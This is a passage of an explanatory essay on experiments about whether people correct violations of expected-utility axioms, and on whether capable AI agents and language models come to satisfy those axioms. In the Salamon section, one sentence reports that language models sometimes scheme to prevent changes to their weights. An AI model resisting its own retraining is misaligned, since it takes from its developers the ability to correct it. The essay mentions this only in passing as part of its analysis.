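Kenneth MacCrimmon ran an early experiment of this kind in 1968. He gave people problems in which they were likely to break various principles of choice, talked through the violations with them and let them change their answers. His subjects seemed to want to correct violations of transitivity, but it is hard to know how much the conversation with him influenced them.

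In Slovic and Tversky's 1974 experiment, 29 subjects each read a written argument against the position they had taken and then chose again. Violations of independence were still the most common pattern afterwards. Many economists took this as a sign that people really do reject the axiom, although the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

### Letting a rule choose

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) had 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates, consider rules of choice before they saw any lotteries. The experimenters drew each rule with colored circles, which stood for unspecified lotteries with prizes between $0 and $30. Subjects could let the rule make a choice for them or make it themselves. Someone who accepted independence agreed that if they chose p over q, the rule would choose a mixture containing p over the same mixture with q in place of p.

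The subjects then made 33 choices between actual lotteries, which the experimenters had picked because they expected people to break the rules. Finally, the experimenters showed subjects each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. Subjects could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine what they were paid.

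The experiment covered six rules. Two of them, transitivity and independence, are VNM axioms. A third, branch independence, requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when a part they share changes, so it directly forbids the Allais choices. The other three were stochastic dominance, consistency (choosing the same way whenever the same question comes up) and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This last rule, which the polite guest seemed to break, says that removing an option you didn't choose should not change your choice. It is different from the independence axiom, despite its name.

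Independence was popular in the abstract. Of the 110 subjects, 83 percent wanted it to choose for them, but 75 percent of those who accepted it then violated it at least once. Across all six rules, people who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who had not. When subjects saw the conflicts, they responded as follows:

| Rule | Violations | Choices corrected | Rule dropped | Left standing |
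|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |

In the few remaining cases, subjects changed their choices and also dropped the rule, or changed them in a way that still broke it.

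Across all six rules, subjects corrected their choices in 47 percent of cases and dropped the rule in 13 percent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the standard axioms are often mistakes by people's own standards, but warn against generalizing too far. Independence did worse on its own than in these pooled figures. Subjects corrected about three quarters of their violations of transitivity, consistency and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but only about a third of their violations of the other three rules, which all involve mixing lotteries or comparing their chances.

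Subjects most often responded to a violation of independence by leaving it alone, and some probably did so because they were tired. Between a subject's first and last opportunity to revise, the share of conflicts left unrevised rose from 31 to 40 percent, which could be chance. In another version of the experiment, where subjects paid $1 to keep a choice for themselves, the share rose from 33 to 65 percent, which is very unlikely to be chance.

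Others may have thought that independence is a good rule with exceptions. These subjects would not accept the axiom, because it covers every lottery, but they would not have rejected the rule entirely. Some subjects may not have understood why their choices conflicted with the rule.

### Rules that nobody should want

Subjects might accept a rule just because an experimenter offers it, or to avoid choosing for themselves. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule. Reversed independence, for example, says that if you choose p over q, you should get the mixture containing q. Only 14 percent of subjects accepted it, so the 83 percent who accepted independence were not simply agreeing to everything.

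At the revision stage, the reversed rules also show how often people will change a choice to fit a rule with no merit, merely because they accepted it earlier. In the laboratory, subjects who had accepted reversed independence changed their choices to fit it in 24 percent of conflicts, compared with 34 percent for the real axiom. In an online follow-up with 500 people, the figure was 31 percent for both.

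Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, made this comparison for every rule in the laboratory data and adjusted for some subjects and rules contributing many more violations than others. Subjects corrected their choices significantly more often for the real rule than for its reverse in only two cases, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. With the original statistical method, the difference was also significant for branch independence.

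Other researchers have relied on the pooled result. Bayle and colleagues examined 86 later papers that cite the experiment and found that 55 used it as evidence that violations are mistakes or that people are willing to correct them.

They also ran a new online experiment on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, with 451 people. On average, subjects corrected 21 percent of their violations of the real rule and 7 percent of their violations of the reversed one. The difference is statistically clear, but even here most violations remained. However, 51 percent of the subjects had accepted the reversed rule. Since that rule would give them the option they had just turned down, many of them probably didn't understand what they were accepting.

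Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who violate independence are better seen as rejecting the axiom than as making a mistake. The comparison with reversed rules doesn't establish this. If people correct violations of independence no more often than violations of an absurd rule, their corrections are poor evidence that they endorse independence, but it doesn't follow that they reject it. Subjects who faced a conflict dropped independence in only 16 percent of cases in the laboratory and 24 percent online.

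The people who accept a reversed rule are also an odd comparison group. In the online follow-up, those who accepted reversed independence tended to do worse on questions about the instructions, so they may also have been more willing to click on whatever the screen offered. Some of the laboratory comparisons use very few cases. Subjects corrected 79 percent of their violations of consistency, but Bayle and colleagues had only seven violations of the reversed rule to compare this with.

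### Savage's argument and Allais's

Nielsen and Rehbeck told subjects how their choices conflicted with a rule, but gave them no reasons for following or breaking it. Humphrey and Kruse returned to Slovic and Tversky's method in 2024, with 147 subjects and real money. They used two problems like Allais's and laid out the options as 100 numbered tickets, 75 of which paid the same whichever option a subject chose. Subjects who had violated the sure-thing principle then read Savage's argument for obeying it, and subjects who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. Everyone then chose again:

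| | Obeyed afterwards | Violated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed at first | 54 | 33 |
| Violated at first | 32 | 28 |

The number of violators hardly changed, going from 60 to 61, or about 41 percent of the subjects, because switches in opposite directions happened to cancel out. More than half of the people who read Savage's argument switched to obeying the principle, and more than a third of those who read Allais's argument switched to violating it.

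The arguments also changed which violations people made. At first, the violators were split fairly evenly between the Allais choices and the opposite pair, B and C. Afterwards, 50 made the Allais choices and only 11 chose B and C. Humphrey and Kruse see this as support for Allais's view that violating the principle can be reasonable. Part of the change comes from the experiment's design, since some subjects read an argument for the Allais choices but nobody read one for B and C. Still, it is hard to think of a good argument for B and C, and Savage's argument persuaded many of the people who had chosen them.

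We can't use these figures to decide whose argument is better, because each argument went only to people who had chosen against it. Savage's readers also included people who had chosen B and C. They may have had no particular reason for their choices, which may have made them easier to persuade.

Much of the apparent contradiction between Humphrey and Kruse's result and Nielsen and Rehbeck's comes from whom each pair of researchers allowed to reconsider. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise their choices only if they had broken a rule they accepted. Among the violators in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, 53 percent corrected themselves, compared with 34 percent for independence in Nielsen and Rehbeck's. Nielsen and Rehbeck never gave people who obeyed independence a reason to break it, so we don't know how many would have been willing to.

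### Giving everyone a chance to revise

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, tried to remove this bias. They let all 237 subjects, mainly students in Bonn, revise every decision, even if the subjects had turned down the rule or had not broken it. They also left out the reversed rules, because an ordinary rule may look better among absurd ones. They called the rules "choice assistants" to make them sound less authoritative.

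They tested transitivity, stochastic dominance, branch independence, and the requirement to treat two lotteries alike when they give the same chances of the same prizes. They did not test the independence axiom in its usual form, which concerns mixing two lotteries with a third, so their results bear on it only through branch independence.

They chose problems in which a person might have a reason to break the rule. In one of them, subjects chose between these two lotteries:

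| Chance | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 percent chance of €30. The first gives a 42 percent chance of €9 and the second gives 38 percent, so the first stochastically dominates the second. But someone who takes the first may win nothing and see that the second would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret could choose the second. About half of the subjects chose a dominated lottery in at least one of two problems like this.

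Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the subject ended up accepting the rule and changed their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the subject ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. They classified 948 cases, one for each of 237 subjects on each of four rules. There was no violation in 59 percent of the cases, and about 16 percent fitted neither description. Of the remaining 240 cases, 167 (about 70 percent) were intentional violations and 73 were mistakes.

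The results are less clear person by person. Of the 237 subjects, 55 broke rules only intentionally, 26 broke them only by mistake, and 26 never broke one. The other 130 didn't fit any of these groups.

The share of intentional violations depends heavily on whether we include people who turned the rule down at the start:

| Rule | All subjects | Only those who first accepted the rule |
|---|---|---|
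| Stochastic dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Same chances, same preference | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

The second column is closer to what Nielsen and Rehbeck did, and it makes violations look much more like mistakes. But it leaves out people who reject a rule from the start, so the first column seems better for judging how many people reject it.

But the way Herweg and colleagues classify violations has a bias in the other direction. They count a violation as a mistake only if the subject goes back and changes their choices. If a subject turns down a rule at the start, breaks it and then clicks through the revision stage without changing anything, the violation counts as intentional, although the subject may only have been tired.

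The researchers replied to this problem that subjects had changed their minds about the rule in 29 percent of the intentional cases, compared with 3 percent of the mistakes. This shows that some of the intentional violators were paying attention. In the other 71 percent of intentional cases, though, the subject had rejected the rule from the start.

Turning down a rule is also weak evidence that a subject rejects it. A subject who expects to follow the rule anyway gains nothing by letting it choose, and people often dislike having choices made for them. Acceptance of the same rule can also vary widely between experiments. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 82 percent of subjects accepted branch independence, while only 40 percent did in Bonn. The two teams used different wording, pictures and sets of rules, so we can't tell which of these caused the gap.

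### Pressure to agree

Subjects may also try to please the experimenter. When told that two of their choices conflict with a rule they accepted, they may think a sensible person would fix the choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid this by letting subjects drop the rule just as easily as change their choices. They also argue that showing people a conflict among their own decisions puts less pressure on them than an expert's argument would.

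The opposite objection is that presenting an axiom abstractly makes people more likely to accept it. A picture of colored circles makes independence look tidy and doesn't show why anyone would want to violate it. Allais's problems make the reason obvious, because one option pays a million dollars for certain. Someone who accepts independence after seeing the circles may never have considered such a case. People can therefore answer differently when asked about a rule in the abstract and in a particular problem, even if they aren't trying to please the experimenter.

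Humphrey and Kruse had some evidence that their subjects were not switching only to please the experimenters. Savage's argument led 53 percent of its readers to switch and Allais's led 36 percent, whereas the two should otherwise have been about equally effective. In a separate experiment, Kruse showed some subjects both arguments instead of only the one against their own choices, and they were about as likely to switch as those who saw only one.

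In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, then showed them pairs of their own choices. About half of the pairs were inconsistent, and the rest were consistent. For each pair, the students said whether it made sense to choose the same way in both situations. The 237 students who came back for a second session a few weeks later revised 46 percent of the inconsistent pairs but only 2 percent of the consistent ones.

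This shows that the students weren't changing their answers just because someone had asked about them. It doesn't rule out pressure to be consistent, since the screen for an inconsistent pair showed them that they had chosen differently in the two questions. But the easiest response was to say that different choices made sense, which led to only one further question, so students who wanted to finish quickly had a reason not to correct themselves.

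### Independence in small steps

Independence is harder to apply than transitivity, because someone who violates transitivity only has to look at three of their own choices to see it. Suppose you prefer $10 for certain to an even chance of $24 or nothing. If we mix each of these half and half with a sure $4, the first becomes an even chance of $10 or $4. The second becomes a 25 percent chance of $24, a 50 percent chance of $4 and a 25 percent chance of nothing. Independence requires you to prefer the first mixture, but a person who sees only the final prizes and chances may not realize that the two pairs of lotteries are related, and may not follow the connection even if an experimenter explains it.

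Bayle and colleagues think this may be why subjects corrected their violations of some rules and not others. The explanation fits most of their results, but it conflicts with their suggestion that people reject independence, since someone who fails to correct a violation because they can't see it hasn't rejected the axiom.

Benjamin and colleagues dealt with the difficulty by dividing independence into six simpler requirements. All the choices came from one decision tree, in which an investor chooses between safe and risky investments at age 35 and perhaps again at age 50. The students saw the same choices in seven formats, which ranged in small steps from single decisions in the tree to plain lists of prizes and chances. Under each requirement, moving from one format to the next should not change the choice. One requirement was that a two-stage lottery is equivalent to the matching single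 draw. In one test of this, 26 percent of the returning students chose differently in the two formats.

The students only had to decide whether two neighboring formats were different enough to justify different choices, not understand independence as a whole. The returning students were inconsistent in 22 percent of the possible cases at the beginning and 8 percent by the end of the second session. Their violations of transitivity fell from 38 to 5 percent of the possible cases.

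Inconsistencies did not become less common for one of the six requirements, which was to choose the same way whether a choice was shown by itself or with the rest of the decision tree in gray. The researchers told the students that the gray parts could have happened but definitely had not. This requirement is separability, the premise that resolute choosers reject and that Gustafsson and Hammond need in their arguments for independence.

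The result supports a more specific view than either "violations are mistakes" or "people reject independence". People seem willing to accept most of what independence requires when they can understand each step. Reflection did not make them more consistent on separability, which is also the step that philosophers find hardest to settle. Benjamin and colleagues connect this step with regret, which could give people a reason to care about what might have happened. The result doesn't show that most of the students reject separability, and it comes from hypothetical choices by undergraduates who were paid the same whatever they chose.

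### Whether more skilled people comply

If people violate independence only because it is complicated, those who are better with numbers should violate it less often, or at least be more willing to correct themselves. Some evidence counts against both predictions.

Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, gave Allais's problems to 259 certified public accountants, with an average of 11 years in practice, and to 648 students. Both groups showed the Allais pattern. They also took a short test of cognitive reflection, made up of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Even people who scored high on this test showed the Allais pattern.

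This makes it unlikely that people choose A and D mainly because they can't handle percentages. Reyna and colleagues think people simplify each problem to its basic meaning. The first problem becomes a choice between getting some money and possibly getting none, so people take the sure million. In the second, both options might pay nothing, so people compare the prizes and take the larger one.

The title of their paper calls this pattern an irrational bias, but the experiment doesn't test whether it is one. The accountants and students had no chance to say whether they would take back their choices. They also answered the two problems separately, so even a skilled accountant could have missed the connection between them.

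Nielsen and Rehbeck did let their online subjects reconsider, and gave them a longer test of cognitive reflection. People with below-average scores corrected their choices in 36 percent of their violations of independence and dropped the axiom in 17 percent. People with above-average scores did the two about equally often, in 27 and 30 percent of their violations.

If the axiom were obviously correct to anyone who understood it, we would expect the opposite. But the test measures how well people resist a tempting answer to a puzzle, so people who do well on it may still have misunderstood the axiom. People who dropped the axiom also took longer to make their first click (41 seconds) than those who corrected their choices (28 seconds). They may have been thinking harder, or they may have been confused.

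### People also persist in violating stochastic dominance

Subjects stood by their violations of stochastic dominance at least as often as their violations of independence. This is a problem for the argument that rationality can't require independence because so many people stand by violating it. Dominance was the most popular of Nielsen and Rehbeck's six rules, and 90 percent of subjects accepted it. Of these, 85 percent then broke it. They left 49 percent of their violations unchanged and dropped the rule in another 21 percent of cases, compared with 47 and 16 percent for independence.

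Very few theorists think that a rational agent may prefer a dominated lottery. Allais kept dominance among his few requirements of rationality, and Buchak's theory satisfies it. If persistent violations of independence showed that rationality does not require it, persistent violations of dominance would show the same about dominance, and most critics of independence would not accept that.

The critics have a good explanation for the violations of dominance, which is that people don't see them. Consider these two options, listed in the way a subject might see them:

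| Option A | Option B |
|---|---|
| 90% chance of $24 | 85% chance of $24 |
| 5% chance of $4 | 5% chance of $22 |
| 5% chance of $3 | 10% chance of $3 |

A dominates B, because both give a 90 percent chance of at least $22, and A gives a better chance of $24 and a better chance of more than $3. But if you compare the options row by row, the top and bottom rows look nearly the same, and B is far better in the middle row. Herweg and colleagues think that the display in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment encouraged subjects to compare options this way and choose the dominated one.

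Their own experiment shows how much the display can matter. They gave their problems to another 112 subjects but listed only each lottery's prizes and chances, without showing what the other lottery would have paid in the same event. Nobody chose a dominated lottery. The plain list made the dominance easy to see and removed the information that would make someone expect regret. The share of intentional violations for the other three rules changed little, staying between 71 and 87 percent.

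A defender of independence can use the same explanation. If half of the violations of dominance remain because people don't see what is wrong with them, perhaps half of the violations of independence remain for the same reason. The critic needs evidence that people who keep violating independence have understood it. To get this evidence, an experimenter could ask subjects to apply independence to several new pairs of lotteries, then let only those who do so correctly decide whether to keep their Allais choices.

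Some of them would probably keep those choices, as Allais did. Their judgments would be much better evidence against the axiom than a count of everyone who left a conflict unresolved. The experimenter would also have to ask them why, because only a reason that an ideal agent could share counts against the axiom as a norm.

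## Whether capable agents come to satisfy the axioms

Some writers on artificial intelligence predict that agents will come closer to satisfying the axioms as they grow more capable or face more pressure. This convergence claim mostly concerns agents that do not exist yet and may think very differently from people, so the accountants' Allais choices do not refute it. A proof that an ideal agent satisfies the axioms would not establish the claim, because real agents may never move toward the ideal.

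The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a strong version of the claim in 2008, writing that a system's preferences fit some utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for nothing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) defends only a weak version, that advanced AI will face "non-zero pressure" to become more coherent. This does not mean that it must satisfy the axioms.

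### How pressure could lead to compliance

The job candidate with cyclic preferences paid the dean $60 and ended up with the original contract. If a trading program has preferences like these, its owners may notice the losses and correct it. If they don't, a competitor whose program has no such cycle will make more money and may take over their business. A program that can examine itself might also detect the problem and revise its own preferences.

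The philosopher Adam Bales describes why developers might push AI systems toward satisfying the axioms. Developers will work hard to make the systems competent, keep the best ones and drop the rest, and use AI to improve AI. If cyclic preferences make a system less competent, by leading it to pay for trades that return it to where it started, this work should tend to remove them.

The argument does not extend to continuity. Suppose an agent refuses to accept any risk, however small, of some terrible outcome. It may pay a penny to remove a 10 percent risk, and just as readily pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-million risk. Bales points out that these payments are not guaranteed losses, because the agent gets a little more safety for each penny. So even if agents learn to avoid every guaranteed loss, they may still violate continuity.

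### Whether exploitation is common and costly

For the other axioms, the argument depends on somebody exploiting the agent. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. If the agent's preference cycle involves a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit the agent this way. A series of ordinary market offers might also lead the agent around the cycle by accident, but probably less often.

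The losses also have to be large enough to be worth preventing. Bales gives the example of a company board on which Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can have a transitive ranking, but their majority votes form a cycle. Many boards still decide by majority vote, even though companies face fierce competition. Perhaps the cycles rarely lose them much money, or voting has advantages that outweigh the losses. A board can also refuse to reopen a settled question, which stops the losses without changing anyone's preferences.

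Satisfying the axioms has drawbacks too. If an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, maximizing expected utility exactly takes an impractical amount of computation, so the agent can at best approximate it. Developers who spend a month making a system's preferences consistent could instead teach it about finance, which might save it more money. Consistent preferences also don't protect an agent from fraud, threats or traders with better information.

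Bales concludes that an agent would probably lose more than it gained by making itself completely immune to money pumps. He still thinks pressure may push AI systems somewhat closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk. This prediction is reasonable but much weaker than Omohundro's.

### Whether an agent would revise itself

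An agent that can rewrite its preferences has to judge the change by the preferences it has now. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and can build a successor whose preferences are transitive. The successor has to lack one of these three preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, even though the original agent prefers C. The change may still be worthwhile if the agent expects to meet many others who would exploit its cyclic preferences.

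The agent could instead keep its preferences and adopt a policy that prevents the losses, as resolute choosers do. *On The Independence Axiom* suggests that the agents most stable under reflection may be ones that violate independence. It cites research on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. The essay does not show that reflection usually leads agents to such a policy, but anyone who predicts that reflection leads to the axioms also has to explain why agents would not stop at one.

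### The dispute over theorems

Many people in AI safety have believed that "coherence theorems" establish a link between being capable and satisfying the axioms. These theorems are supposed to prove that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless its preferences fit expected utility theory. A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another that was better in some way it cares about and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems people cite and argued that none of them proves this. The VNM theorem is not about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, is about them, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

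Money-pump arguments link violations of the axioms to losses, but they need further premises, and predicting what agents will do requires different premises from saying what they should do. Gustafsson assumes that rational agents ignore branches that can no longer happen. To predict the behavior of advanced agents, we would have to assume that they will actually ignore those branches. Thornley doubts this, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they do not apply to such an agent either.

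One commenter found a flaw in this policy. Suppose you turn down X for a gamble that looks better, and the gamble goes badly. Someone then offers you a slightly worse version of X, which is still better than what you have. You would have to refuse it under the policy. Thornley agreed, and restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

Another commenter, habryka, objected that coherence theorems obviously exist and that hardly anyone had claimed they prove what advanced AI will do. He also found completeness reasonable, and asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system without it. Someone suggested a system that lacks the resources to work out a preference between every pair of options. Thornley replied that he was denying the fairly modest claim that every agent whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory would pursue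 a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.

Charlie Steiner objected that the preferences of an agent following Thornley's policy may come to look complete, even though they have gaps internally, because each choice limits what the agent will accept later. Thornley accepts part of this. If the agent turns down B for A, it must afterward refuse anything worse than B. But it may still have no preference between A and B, or between A and a slightly improved B. After enough varied choices, the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but it might take a very long time to face that many choices, or never do so.

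A commenter, Lucius, added that decision theory is only about behavior, so the agent's inner gaps don't matter. Thornley answered with an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. If the agent cares only about flavors, it is wasting money and may change its behavior, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it has no reason to change. So we can't predict what it will do until we specify the outcomes, which is the problem that redescription raised for the other two claims.

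Thornley seems right about what the theorems prove, but that doesn't show that advanced agents will stay far from the axioms. Another participant suggested that expected utility maximizers may be a simple and natural kind of agent, so developers who try to build the most powerful agent they can will probably get something close to one. This conjecture about how people build agents may be true, but money pumps don't settle it.

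### Salamon's question

Anna Salamon doubts that all minds converge, and asks in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* whether the VNM agent is only one of several stable forms that a mind can grow into. Salamon uses "VNM agent" to mean an agent whose utility function never changes, which is more than the axioms require.

Language models sometimes behave like agents that maximize expected utility, for instance by scheming to prevent changes to their weights, the numbers that developers adjust in training. This may be because any sufficiently smart mind becomes such an agent, or because the models are imitating what people have written about dangerous machines. People, too, may calculate expected utilities because they are trying to follow the theory. Salamon guesses that minds can follow several simple patterns, and that agents who believe in one of them get better at following it, at least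 for a while.

An economy may be an example of something that becomes more powerful without coming to satisfy independence. Suppose some farmers fear a flood and spend money preparing for it. If the year turns out dry, they have less left to spend, so other people's tastes have more influence on what the economy produces. Adding a chance of a flood can change what the economy "prefers" in a dry year, which violates independence. Yet economies become more powerful over time. Salamon calls this only a "maybe-example" because it is unclear how an economy would protect itself from thieves and invading armies. But Salamon also doesn't know how a VNM agent would stop parts of itself from acquiring new goals.

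In a reply, Steven Byrnes argued that agents that care only about the distant future will outcompete agents that also care about other things, because they will have more effect on the distant future. Salamon was not sure, and suggested that an agent that wants only to map one branch of mathematics might get further by creating researchers who enjoy mathematics in general, since they would need less supervision. The agents that spread would then differ from the agent that created them.

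Byrnes's argument is also about what agents want, which the axioms don't specify. An AI that wants both to make paperclips and to keep humans in control can satisfy all four axioms. If it loses to an AI that wants only paperclips, the winner doesn't satisfy the axioms any better than the loser did.

### Tests on language models

Developers release language models in many sizes, so researchers can check whether more capable models violate the axioms less often. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They asked the models which of two outcomes they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. A model that answered at random would have cyclic preferences in about a quarter of sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 percent.

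Mazeika and colleagues also estimated a utility for each outcome from how often a model chose it, and checked whether each lottery's utility matched the expected utility of its prizes. The errors were smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This was true even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the result of an election, where the correlation between MMLU score and error was about −0.68.

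*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests models separately on each of the four axioms. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that did not. But in the tests of continuity and independence, the sample prompts included the instruction "Your goal should be to maximize your monetary gain." A model that follows this instruction can pass by doing arithmetic, whatever it would have chosen without the instruction.

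The questions were also easier than the axioms they represented. In the sample question on independence, the model chose between these two lotteries:

| Chance | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | $30 | $20 |
| 33% | $10 | $10 |

Option A is better in one case and the same in the other, so even an agent that makes the Allais choices would take it.

To test continuity, the researchers offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5. A model passed if it switched only once. An agent that refused every gamble until the chance reached 100 percent would pass, although it violates continuity. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that continuity places no restriction on preferences when there are only finitely many options.

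Researchers also use "completeness" to mean several different things. Mazeika and colleagues took more decisive answers as a sign of it. Tak and colleagues counted a model's preferences as complete if it gave the same answer when they swapped the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures whether the model picks one of the listed options. Unlike Savage's small bonus, none of these measures distinguishes an agent that is indifferent from one that cannot compare the options.

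Another part of Tak and colleagues' study suggests that models that reason before answering can still be exploited. The researchers asked a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, for the lowest price at which it would sell goods such as a mug or a notebook, and the highest price it would pay for the same goods. The selling prices averaged $5.17 and the buying prices $7.89. Someone who bought these goods from the model and sold them back could make up to $2.72 per item on average, and could repeat the trade. Nobody traded with the model this way, so it lost no money and had no reason to change its prices.

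### What could produce these results

Training on human text is a more likely explanation than exploitation for why larger models have fewer preference cycles, since nobody was trading with the models. People broadly agree that certain outcomes are better than others, and a model that learns this ranking well will rarely contradict it. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have utilities more similar to each other's, and they suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping data.

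Further training does not always make models more consistent. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 models in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025). The models generally satisfied transitivity, and the only violations occurred in versions that Meta had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. If commercial pressure steadily removed violations, we would not expect to find them only in the versions meant for users.

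Like the students in Tversky's experiment on cycles, a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that researchers first need a standard for when such answers amount to a preference.

### Evidence of a trend

Evidence from animals seems to count against the convergence claim. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's observation that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms, while people violate them in various ways. One explanation is that more intelligent agents notice more differences between outcomes, and so have more preferences to keep consistent. Another is that people may look inconsistent only because researchers describe outcomes too coarsely. Researchers therefore have to fix the outcomes for each agent in advance to compare agents of different abilities.

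To test whether capable agents come to satisfy the axioms, researchers have to vary the agents' ability separately from the pressure on them to be consistent. For example, they could take models of several sizes and train some copies of each in a market where other traders exploit inconsistent preferences, and other copies in a market where nobody does. Afterward, they could give all the models Allais's problems and choices in which one option gains a small bonus, without telling them what to maximize. If the claim is right, the larger models and those that faced exploiters should violate the axioms less often. If the models that faced exploiters learned to refuse losing trades but still made the common choices in Allais's problems, which violate independence, they would have learned to avoid losses without coming to satisfy the axioms.
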